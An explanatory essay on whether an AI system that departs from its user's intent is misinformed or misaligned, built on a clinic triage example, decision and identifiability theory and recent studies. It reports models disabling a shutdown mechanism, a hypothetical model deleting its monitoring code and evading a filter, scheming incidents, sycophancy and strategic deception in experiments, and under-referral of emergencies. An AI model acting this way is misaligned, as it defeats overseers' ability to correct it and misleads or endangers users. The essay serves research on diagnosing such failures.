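# Testing whether an AI system that departs from its user's intent is misinformed or misaligned

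## Wrong beliefs and different aims as explanations of the same failure

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that does something its user did not want may be misinformed or misaligned. It is misinformed if it had the right aim but lacked information or held false beliefs, and misaligned if it had the facts right but acted toward an outcome the user did not choose. The two can look identical from outside. Economists and statisticians have long faced the same difficulty with people, because they see what someone chose and have to work out both what the person believed and what the person wanted.

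### A triage assistant and its threshold

In this invented example, the user is a clinic that has an AI assistant read patients' charts and flag the patients a doctor should see. The assistant can err by flagging a healthy patient, which wastes a doctor's time, or by failing to flag an ill one. The clinic considers a missed illness 4 times as bad as a false alarm, so its cost ratio is 4.

The assistant should flag a patient when the risk of illness is high enough that flagging would do less harm on average than not flagging. If 100 patients each have a 30% risk, about 30 of them are ill and 70 are not. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm and each missed illness as four, we get 70 units for flagging everyone and 120 for flagging nobody, so flagging does less harm. Decision theorists call the averages per patient, 0.7 and 1.2 units, the expected costs of the two options.

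For any risk p and cost ratio k, flagging has an expected cost of 1 − p and not flagging has an expected cost of k × p. Flagging is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ k × p, which rearranges to:

flag if p ≥ 1/(1 + k)

With a cost ratio of 4 the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

Medicine has used this rule for decades. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold for treating a patient as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy patient loses by it. A dangerous but treatable disease has a large B and therefore a low threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, whereas they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. Experiments on language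 models also use the rule. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, assigned a loss of 100 to needless academic support and 1,000 to failing to help a student who then drops out, which puts the threshold at about 9%.

The derivation assumes that the cost of a miss is the same at every level of risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent also defines the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot. They also note that clinicians often depart from the thresholds the rule prescribes. The triage assistant's 20% figure is therefore a standard that follows from the clinic's stated costs, and a system trained on records of medical practice cannot be expected to arrive at it unprompted.

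### Two explanations that fit

Suppose the assistant reads the chart of a patient whose true risk is 30% and does not flag the patient. Given the clinic's costs, this is a divergence, a difference between what the system did and what its user wanted. It is still a divergence if the patient turns out to be healthy, as 7 in 10 such patients will.

The assistant may underestimate the chance of illness. The odds that this patient is ill are 30 to 70. If the assistant halves them to 15 to 70, it acts on a probability of 15/85, or about 18%. That is below the 20% threshold for flagging, so the assistant will leave the patient unflagged even if it weighs errors exactly as the clinic does.

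Or perhaps the assistant has the risk exactly right and treats a missed illness as only 2 times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold is then 1/3, about 33%, and a patient at 30% falls short of it. (The two assistants would in fact agree about every other patient as well, so a longer record of their choices would not help.)

Three terms help distinguish the explanations. A belief is the probability a system acts on, whether or not it reports that probability. An objective is the ranking or cost function over outcomes that its choices serve, which for the triage assistant reduces to one number, the cost ratio. A decision rule turns the belief and the objective into an action. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this for large language models (LLMs). In its model, a decision-maker has a subjective probability for each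 state of the world and a loss for each pairing of action and state, and it picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The paper treats whether LLMs behave this way as an empirical question. Saying that "the assistant believes 18%" therefore means that it chooses as a cost-minimiser would at a risk of 18%, without implying any view about machine minds.

### The same dispute over a real triage system

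In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how urgently to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, using 60 clinician-written cases in 16 variants each. Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. In its explanations for the asthma cases, the service mentioned mildly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning and then discounted it. Accuracy was lowest for the most and the least urgent cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data had too few such cases. On that explanation, the system fails because it has wrong beliefs about how ill these patients are.

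Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, retested the same cases and reached a different conclusion. The version of the service that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested was no longer available, so they studied GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, along with several others. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 at ranking emergencies above other cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so they seemed to have the necessary knowledge. When the prompt added that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as serious as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the true emergencies to the right place, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against over-referral explains much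 of the failure.

The cost ratio explains much of the failure, but probably not all of it. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms, so catching more without extra false alarms is a hint that something besides the cost ratio was wrong. Yamin and colleagues report that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, and they suggest that it may not have been following any single consistent cost ratio. The evidence is also narrow, because the 64 emergency responses come from just two clinical scenarios, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, so a misreading of that one condition could produce most of the headline miss rate.

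The failure could also come from the test format rather than from the system's beliefs or objectives. The original prompt made the service pick one of four letters and banned clarifying questions, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this format caused some of the failures. In its trials, a more natural exchange raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and the models triaged diabetic ketoacidosis correctly every time.

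### Five causes

"Wrong beliefs or different aims" is therefore too coarse a question. At least five distinct causes could leave the 30% patient unflagged.

| Cause | Risk the assistant acts on | Cost ratio it acts on | What gets the patient flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information about the world | 18%, correct for an incomplete chart | 4 | The missing test result |
| False belief about the world | 18%, despite a complete chart | 4 | A corrected risk estimate |
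| Ignorance of what the user wants | 30% | 2, as a guess at the clinic's ratio | A statement that the ratio is 4 |
| Different objective | 30% | 2, whatever the clinic states | Retraining, or moving the decision elsewhere |
| Random or execution error | 30% | 4 | Often just a second run |

An assistant with missing information may still reason correctly. Suppose a patient's chart lacks a blood test, and 18% of patients with similar charts are ill. Then 18% is the right estimate from that chart. But the gap in information can also result from the system's objective, because a system can often ask for what it lacks. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) criticizes autonomous triage because the model had enough knowledge to ask for the details that patients leave out, but nothing in its objective led it to do so.

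Whether an AI system acted on a false belief or a different objective can determine how its action is graded. In a test scenario from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an AI assistant can enter an override code that stops a rescue, and someone dies. The grading instruction requires the grader to count this as harmful only if the assistant understood what the code did. An assistant that entered the code believing it would confirm the emergency dispatch passes, although the action and the death are the same.

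An assistant that doesn't know what the user wants is misinformed here, even though it acts on the wrong cost ratio, as an assistant with a different objective would. It aims to apply the clinic's ratio but mistakenly believes that ratio is 2. Language models are prone to this sort of error because they often don't recognize that they are guessing. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues removed one or both error costs from half of their test items and put irrelevant text in their place. Under plain prompting, the six small models they tested correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11 to 43% of items.

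If the clinic has stated its ratio, and the assistant has the risk right and can do the arithmetic but still acts on a ratio of 2, the remaining explanation is a different objective. The last possibility is execution error, where the belief and the objective are both correct but the action does not follow from them. In the same experiments, again under plain prompting, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability the model had reported in the same response. Repeated runs can show how much of this inconsistency is random.

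A wrong belief and a different aim can also combine to produce a failure. Suppose the assistant puts a patient's risk at 25% and treats a missed case as 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so it flags only patients whose risk is above about 29%. It leaves this patient unflagged, but correcting either the risk estimate or the ratio alone would get the patient flagged. Neither error can therefore be singled out as the cause, and an investigator who finds one may stop before finding the other.

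### Why the cause matters for the remedy

More information or clearer instructions can correct gaps in knowledge, false beliefs and ignorance of the user's wishes, but not a different objective. Even with every test result there is, the assistant with its own ratio of 2 will still leave unflagged each patient whose risk it puts between 20% and 33%, although it will be more accurate about which patients those are.

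Distinguishing wrong beliefs from different aims matters more when the system has more access. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical AI company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would work around the filter, and the company would need far more expensive measures. The post also collects ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated, models working on maths problems disobeyed instructions by disabling a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear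 that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems, which suggests that the models hadn't understood what the user wanted.

Developers already plan around a similar division. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake as a system causing harm without knowing that it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. For mistakes, the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering, such as better capabilities, staged deployment and automatic checks on actions. For misalignment, it recommends treating the system as an untrusted insider and restricting and monitoring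 what it can access. The paper defines "knowing" very broadly, to include a system that training has led to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. An assistant convinced that the clinic is wrong about its own costs would therefore count as misaligned under the paper's definition. It also counts as misaligned here, because it acts on a ratio the clinic has rejected.

Correct information repairs a misinformed system's behaviour less reliably in practice than in the table. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a scheduling task in which hostile agents kept claiming on a shared message board that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where other agents had accepted the claim, asking them again with the full conversation in view produced the false answer 58% of the time. Deleting the repeated claims cut that to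 2%, while deleting only the message rated most necessary left it at 50%. The agents' choices changed much less than their answers. Where a more rewarding option existed, they still repeated their original choice 60% of the time, down from 82%. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, similarly report that truthful correction of models trained on false documents restored the fact but not the decisions based on it. An assistant that keeps misjudging patients after a correction may therefore still be misinformed.

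A different objective is sometimes easy to work around, but only if the model reports its probabilities honestly. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues point out that a hospital can apply its own threshold to those probabilities. The assistant that acts on a ratio of 2 would then report 30%, the clinic's software would compare that with its 20% threshold, and the doctor would see the patient.

It is hard to say how often the question comes up outside the laboratory. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but their wider category of scheming-related behaviour includes single actions that go against a user's intentions, and any of the five causes can produce one. The incidents are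 therefore better read as cases that need a diagnosis than as a count of misaligned systems.

### What evidence an investigator can get

The clinic knows which charts the assistant flagged, and it may also know which patients turned out to be ill. If 30 of every 100 unflagged patients with similar charts turn out to be ill, the clinic learns that the true risk was 30% and that its own rule would have flagged them. It still doesn't know whether the assistant was acting on a risk estimate of 18% or 30%.

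An evaluator can ask the assistant to state its estimate of the risk. An answer of 18% would point to a wrong belief and an answer of 30% to a different cost ratio, provided the assistant acts on the number it states. Asking for the cost ratio is less promising, because Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that the ratios models reported often didn't match the ones their decisions implied.

The clinic can also give the assistant new information and watch how it responds. Suppose the clinic says that this patient's risk is 30%. An assistant that had underestimated the risk will now flag the patient if it accepts the figure, but one that counts a missed illness as only twice as bad as a false alarm will not. If the clinic then states that a missed illness counts 4 times as much as a false alarm, an assistant that had been guessing at the ratio will flag the patient too. An assistant that is attached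 to its own ratio will still refuse, unless it has a reason to hide that attachment.

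## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from objectives

The assistant that halves the odds but keeps the clinic's ratio of 4 and the one with correct odds and a ratio of 2 agree about every patient because the triage rule merges belief and objective into a single number. "Flag if p ≥ 1/(1 + k)" rearranges to:

flag if k × p/(1 − p) ≥ 1

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds of illness, so the decision depends on the cost ratio times the assistant's estimate of those odds. If the true odds are o, the first assistant computes 4 × o/2 and the second computes 2 × o, both of which equal 2o.

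| True risk | Risk after halving the odds | Halved odds × 4 | Correct odds × 2 | Both assistants | Clinic's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.22 | Don't flag | Don't flag |
| 20% | 11% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Don't flag | Flag |
| 30% | 18% | 0.86 | 0.86 | Don't flag | Flag |
| 40% | 25% | 1.33 | 1.33 | Flag | Flag |
| 60% | 43% | 3.00 | 3.00 | Flag | Flag |

Many other assistants would produce the same record. One could double the odds and treat the two errors as equally bad. Another could cut the odds to a quarter and treat a missed illness as 8 times as bad as a false alarm, which is more weight than the clinic gives it. So we can't even tell from the record whether the assistant gives missed illness too little weight or too much. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. The flags identify only the product of the two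 factors, however many patients the record covers.

A single weight for all missed illnesses matches the assistant's error only if it gets the odds wrong by the same factor for everyone, but separate weights can match an error limited to one condition. If the assistant halves the odds for asthma patients only, its record shows a threshold of 33% for asthma and 20% for everything else. An assistant that judges the odds correctly but counts a missed asthma attack as 2 and any other missed illness as 4 would leave the same record. On the choices alone, the cluster of asthma misses in the ChatGPT Health test fits a lower weight on missing asthma just as well as a misreading of the condition.

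### Trading probabilities against utilities

The trade works for any decision under uncertainty. Suppose an agent gives each state of the world s a probability p(s), and taking action a in state s is worth u(a, s) to it. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all states of p(s) × u(a, s). Now take any other set of probabilities q that rules out none of the states p allows, and define a new utility:

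v(a, s) = p(s) × u(a, s) / q(s)

Multiplying v by q gives p(s) × u(a, s) in every state. An agent with beliefs q and utilities v therefore assigns each action the same expected utility as an agent with beliefs p and utilities u does.

For a patient with a true risk of 30%, the assistant with correct beliefs and a ratio of 2 puts the cost of a missed illness at 2 and of a false alarm at 1, so its expected costs are 0.7 for flagging and 0.6 for not flagging. An assistant that believes the risk is 3/17, about 18%, can have the same expected costs. Dividing as above, its cost is 0.6 ÷ (3/17) = 3.4 for a missed illness and 0.7 ÷ (14/17) = 0.85 for a false alarm, a ratio of exactly 4. Because the two assistants have the same expected costs as well as the same decision, studying how often each chooses the worse option when the two are close wouldn't help tell them apart.

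Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic account of how choices reveal beliefs, rules out this trade by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. For example, $100 must be worth the same whether or not it rains. Dividing by q(s) generally violates this assumption, so v is no longer allowed. Bets can then reveal beliefs. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 on a fair coin toss must think that rain is more likely than not.

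Robert Aumann raised an objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a $100 bet on her survival to the same bet on a coin toss even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, because the money will mean little to him if she dies. Under Savage's method, his preference would imply that he thinks she is more likely to live than die. One could treat "$100 with her alive" and "$100 with her dead" as different outcomes, but Savage's theory would then require him to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that delivers "$100 with her alive" in the state where she has died.

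Edi Karni and others have raised the deeper objection that no pattern of choices can show that a person's utilities are the same size in every state. Savage's axioms can require the person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but equal size is a convention, and the "unique" probability is unique only once we adopt it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated this with currencies. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in another, and someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first state and receiving one in the second. An analyst who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both states will conclude that the person thinks the states equally likely. An analyst who assumes this of a yen will see indifference between 100 yen in the first state and 200 in the second, and conclude that the person thinks the first state twice as likely.

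Triage is a difficult case even if we accept the convention. A missed illness can happen only if the patient is ill and a false alarm only if the patient is healthy, so neither error can occur in both states and serve as the fixed point. With a human doctor, we could add a side bet in money, since $100 is presumably worth the same to the doctor whatever a stranger's blood test shows. It isn't obvious what could replace money for an AI assistant, which is one reason to ask it for a probability directly.

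### Inferring a reward from a sequence of actions

An AI agent usually takes many actions in a row, each of which changes the situation it faces next. A long record of these actions might seem to hold more clues about the agent's objective. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores situations or actions. The system then learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, to collect as much reward as it can over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts with a policy and an environment and looks for a reward function that the policy maximizes.

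More than one reward function almost always fits an agent's behavior. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish three reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything the agent does. Second, rescaling a reward doesn't change which actions are best, so an agent that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 from four states behaves in every possible environment like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call these two ambiguities representational and regard them as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They call the third ambiguity experimental. It arises when two rewards that differ in substance make the same actions optimal in the environment under study.

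Better experiments can remove the experimental ambiguity. Observing the agent in several environments leaves only the rewards consistent with its behavior in all of them. Amin and Singh prove that an investigator who can freely choose how actions lead to outcomes needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover any non-constant reward up to rescaling. If the investigator must choose from a limited set of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to optimal.

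In the triage example, suppose the clinic has watched the assistant leave a patient with a 10% risk unflagged and flag one with a 60% risk. If the assistant has the risks right, its cost ratio is between 2/3 and 9. If it next leaves a patient with a 30% risk unflagged and flags one with a 40% risk, the range shrinks to between 1.5 and about 2.3. A few more patients with risks near one third would narrow the range to values close to 2.

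That answer depends on the assistant estimating the risks correctly. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, and an agent that misjudges how an environment works generally won't. If the clinic shows the same patients to the assistant that halves the odds, the clinic's estimate will again approach 2 as it runs more experiments, even though this assistant's real ratio is 4.

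Changing the actions' consequences doesn't help either. Suppose the clinic adds a follow-up call that catches half of all missed illnesses before they do harm, and both assistants know this. Each now expects half as much harm from leaving a patient unflagged, so both raise their threshold for flagging from 33% to 50%. This shows that both take patient outcomes into account, but it doesn't make them any easier to tell apart.

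Sequences also bring an ambiguity of their own, called reward shaping. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its general form. Pick any number h(s) for each state, charge the agent h(s) when it acts in that state, and pay it the discounted value of h at the state it expects to reach next:

new reward = old reward + β × expected h(next state) − h(current state)

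where β is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. Payments and charges cancel along the way, apart from a constant set by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. The new reward has the old environment's probabilities built into it, though, and if the environment changes, the two rewards can recommend different actions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its reward up to a constant. That proof too takes the agent's beliefs about each environment as given.

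### When the assumed link from reward to behaviour is wrong

Every IRL method must assume a rule that connects an agent's reward to its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule a behavioural model and study the three most common ones. In the first, the agent always acts optimally. In the second, the probability that it chooses an action rises exponentially with the action's value. In the third, it keeps its behaviour as random as it can while still earning reward. For each model, they work out which rewards cannot be told apart even by someone who knows the whole policy. They call a reward partially identifiable when behaviour rules out some candidates but leaves more than one.

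Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the behavioural model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. People discount the future and respond to risk in ways that the standard models leave out, and Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to write an error-free model of human behaviour. They derive exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from each model before the inference fails. They report that in earlier experiments, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, though a better model shrinks them. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic.

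An analyst can easily be wrong about which options an AI system believes it has. Suppose the triage assistant falsely believes that it may flag at most ten patients a day, so on busy days it leaves quite sick people unflagged. An analyst who doesn't know about this belief will conclude that the assistant's objective gives little weight to missed illnesses, when the false belief is the actual cause.

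Skalse and Abate note that someone who only wants to copy an agent's behaviour can accept a wrong inferred reward as long as the copy performs well. But an investigator who wants to know what the agent was trying to do needs the correct reward.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Fixing a behavioural model in advance may be too risky, but we cannot solve this by inferring the model and the reward together from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. It describes an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains everything about how the agent turns its reward into actions, including its biases, mistakes and false beliefs. One triage assistant has the reward "a missed illness counts 4" and the planner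 "halve the odds, then minimise expected cost". The other has the reward "a missed illness counts 2" and the planner "use the correct odds, then minimise expected cost". A pair is compatible with a policy if the planner turns the reward into that policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann then consider the easiest case for the observer, who already knows what the agent would do in every state. Observing more behaviour therefore cannot resolve any ambiguity that remains.

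"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models an agent as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. Its first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns the policy in question. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

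This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly such a helper could do by its regret, the gap between what its policy earns under a given reward and what the best policy would have earned. They use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) showing that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward. The agent's behaviour doesn't rule out that reward, so the helper could face that much regret.

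A planner that ignores its reward is a silly explanation, of course, and scientists normally get rid of silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Writing π for the observed policy, they construct three pairs that fit it and that nobody would accept as a description of an agent:

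- **No reward at all, with a planner that always returns π.** The triage assistant wants nothing and simply flags the patients it flags.
- **A reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.** The assistant values flagging patients above 33% and leaving the others, purely for its own sake.
- **The same reward with its sign reversed, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward.** The assistant dislikes every decision it makes and always does what it dislikes most.

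Given a program for π, each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few more lines to write. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because running its planner on its reward produces π. The three pairs are therefore within a small constant of the length of the simplest compatible pair, so a preference for simplicity cannot be relied on to reject them.

The sign reversal also works on sensible pairs. If a planner p turns a reward R into π, then the negated planner, which flips the sign of its input before doing what p does, turns −R into π, because the two minus signs cancel. In the triage case, the new pair describes an assistant whose objective is to cause as many missed illnesses and false alarms as possible, weighted 4 to 1, and that reliably picks the action it expects to serve that objective worst. This description adds little more than two minus signs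 to the original, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a well-meaning agent to a malicious one that is perfectly incompetent.

The last step of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. They argue that the true pair, the one that matches our considered judgement of what a person wants and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their reasons are qualitative. A true account of a person's biases would contain a great deal of numerical detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. Finally, centuries of effort have produced no simple method for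 inferring someone's values from their behaviour.

### How far the objections reach

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. Their result covers languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. A language that the result doesn't cover has to have the true pair built into it.

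Penalising running time doesn't reliably rule out the degenerate pairs, though it could count against pairs that are short to write but slow to run because they compute π again for each possible action they check. Armstrong and Mindermann repeat the analysis with measures that include such a penalty. The pair with no reward survives unchanged, and the other two survive if the planner can read the program for the reward. Banning these three specific pairs also does little to solve the problem. Splitting the states in two and using a different degenerate pair on each half produces a new pair that the ban doesn't cover and that is nearly as short.

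The conjecture about the true pair is easier to dispute. The shortest program for an agent's policy may compute that policy from the agent's beliefs and goals, because that is how the agent works. The paper does not prove otherwise, and the evidence about chocolate and wine concerns people. The triage assistant may well be such an agent, since "estimate the odds, multiply by the ratio, compare with 1" is a very compact description of what it does.

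Even if this objection succeeds, it shows only that the true pair of beliefs and objectives is among the simplest, along with the negated pair and the degenerate ones. The true pair may still be simpler than the negated pair, which needs a couple of extra minus signs, but that favours it only slightly. Under a standard simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves a theory's probability, so a three-bit difference gives odds of 8 to 1. In most of science, new data would then turn a slight preference into a firm one. Here the rival theories predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing more behaviour cannot change the odds.

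Preferring simpler explanations also biases an investigator toward calling the assistant misaligned rather than misinformed. "Correct odds, ratio 2" is slightly shorter to describe than "halved odds, ratio 4", because it needs no instruction to halve anything. Accurate beliefs are the easiest to describe, so an investigator who follows the shorter description will blame the objective whenever the assistant's error is a constant factor. If the description starts from the clinic's stated ratio of 4, each explanation needs one correction and the bias disappears.

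The most practically important objection for AI is that we can look inside the system, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can win only if he has the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big, and judge from his manner that he probably will. These explanations give her opposite objectives, but both fit her call because they also give her different beliefs about Bob's hand. If we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether she works out her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are poor. This works only if we correctly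 understand what each part of the procedure represents.

People often agree about each other's motives without examining anyone's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They argue that these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

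The theorem also applies to evidence that doesn't look like choices. A policy covers everything an agent does, so it includes the assistant's answer when asked for its risk estimate and its reaction when the clinic tells it the true risk. This evidence can separate the two assistants, but only with an added assumption, such as that the assistant acts on the number it reports or believes what the clinic tells it. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming the beliefs or the objective outright, and an investigator can test some of them.

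### Fixing one side to find the other

Economists face a version of this problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that developed separately from IRL. They try to infer what people want and expect from the decisions they make over time. Rawat and Rust show how close the two fields have become and set out which assumptions make this inference possible.

These models start from the fact that people in the same recorded situation often choose differently. The usual explanation is that each person sees something the analyst doesn't. With a convenient assumption about those unseen factors, and with the noise scaled to 1, the choice probabilities satisfy:

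log(probability of a / probability of b) = Q(a) − Q(b)

Q, an action's total value, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the agent expects to follow. Observed choices reveal differences in Q, which combines reward and expectation. With ten situations and two actions, observed choices provide 10 independent numbers, while the discount factor, rewards and beliefs that produced them contain 211 by Rawat and Rust's count.

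They illustrate the danger with what they call a trivial estimator, which sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If the assistant flags a certain kind of patient 10% of the time, flagging such a patient earns log 0.1 and not flagging earns log 0.9. This reward fits perfectly, whatever the agent does. The probabilities in any situation sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every situation has a future value of zero. Future value therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice, and choosing by immediate reward alone reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. The estimator closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever π does. When the clinic introduces its follow-up call, the trivial reward predicts no change in behaviour, because it assigns value to the act of flagging and none to the patient's health.

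To separate beliefs from rewards, an investigator has to know or assume one of them independently of the choices. If we know the rewards, choices can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, we can then infer from the direction of each serve how likely the player thinks each option is to succeed.

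Choices can reveal rewards if we know the chooser's beliefs, the discount factor, and the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this to people reading serialised fiction online. Because a reader can always stop, Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping at zero and inferred the value of reading on from how often people continued. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor still fits past behaviour perfectly, but gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions.

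In the triage example the two routes look like this:

| What the investigator takes as given | What the flags then imply | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's cost ratio is 4 | It halves the odds | A misaligned assistant looks misinformed |
| The assistant's beliefs match the true risks | Its cost ratio is 2 | A misinformed assistant looks misaligned |
| Neither | The ratio times the distortion of the odds is 2 | No diagnosis to get wrong |

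Economists most often take the second row and assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. This can be a sensible approximation for people who have made the same decision many times. But for an AI system that has just done something its user didn't want, it rules out in advance one of the two explanations under investigation, that the system was misinformed. The tennis study's premise doesn't carry over easily either, because we know what a professional tennis player wants from a match, while what the AI system wants is in dispute.

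Some questions can be answered without knowing whether the assistant is misinformed or misaligned. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions about behaviour under changed conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data. The clinic can forecast next month's flags without knowing which explanation is correct. The two explanations lead to different forecasts once someone corrects the assistant's risk estimates, which is usually the repair the clinic is considering.

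### An argument that flawed world models are to blame

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the first row of the table to language models. They argue that sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception are rational responses to mistaken beliefs about the world. Others attribute deception to bad goals, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues do in their definition of scheming.

In the model of sycophancy, an agent wants approval and can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The agent oversimplifies by assuming that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose users approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreements. An agent that knew both rates would correct them. But an agent that has always agreed sees 60% approval, infers that corrections would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. An agent that began by correcting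 sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and keeps correcting. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting outcome exactly when users approve of more than half of corrections and fewer than half of agreements. If users approve of fewer than half of both, each action makes the other look better, and the agent switches back and forth.

In experiments on six model families, with simulated approval visible in their recent history, the models' behaviour broadly followed this map. They were reliably honest in the predicted region, varied from run to run where both actions were usually rewarded, and switched between actions most often where neither was. The switching is the best evidence for the theory, because an agent with a stable objective and an accurate picture of its rewards would have no reason to keep switching unless the two actions were equally good.

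Xu and colleagues tested deception with a game in which honesty scored 10 points, successful deception scored 100 and getting caught scored −100. Deception has the higher expected score if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. System prompts gave the models different beliefs about that chance. Models with the overconfident prompt, meant to represent a belief between 0 and 10%, deceived almost every time, even as the true chance approached certainty. Models with the pessimistic prompt, meant to represent 90 to 100%, almost never did, even when there was no risk.

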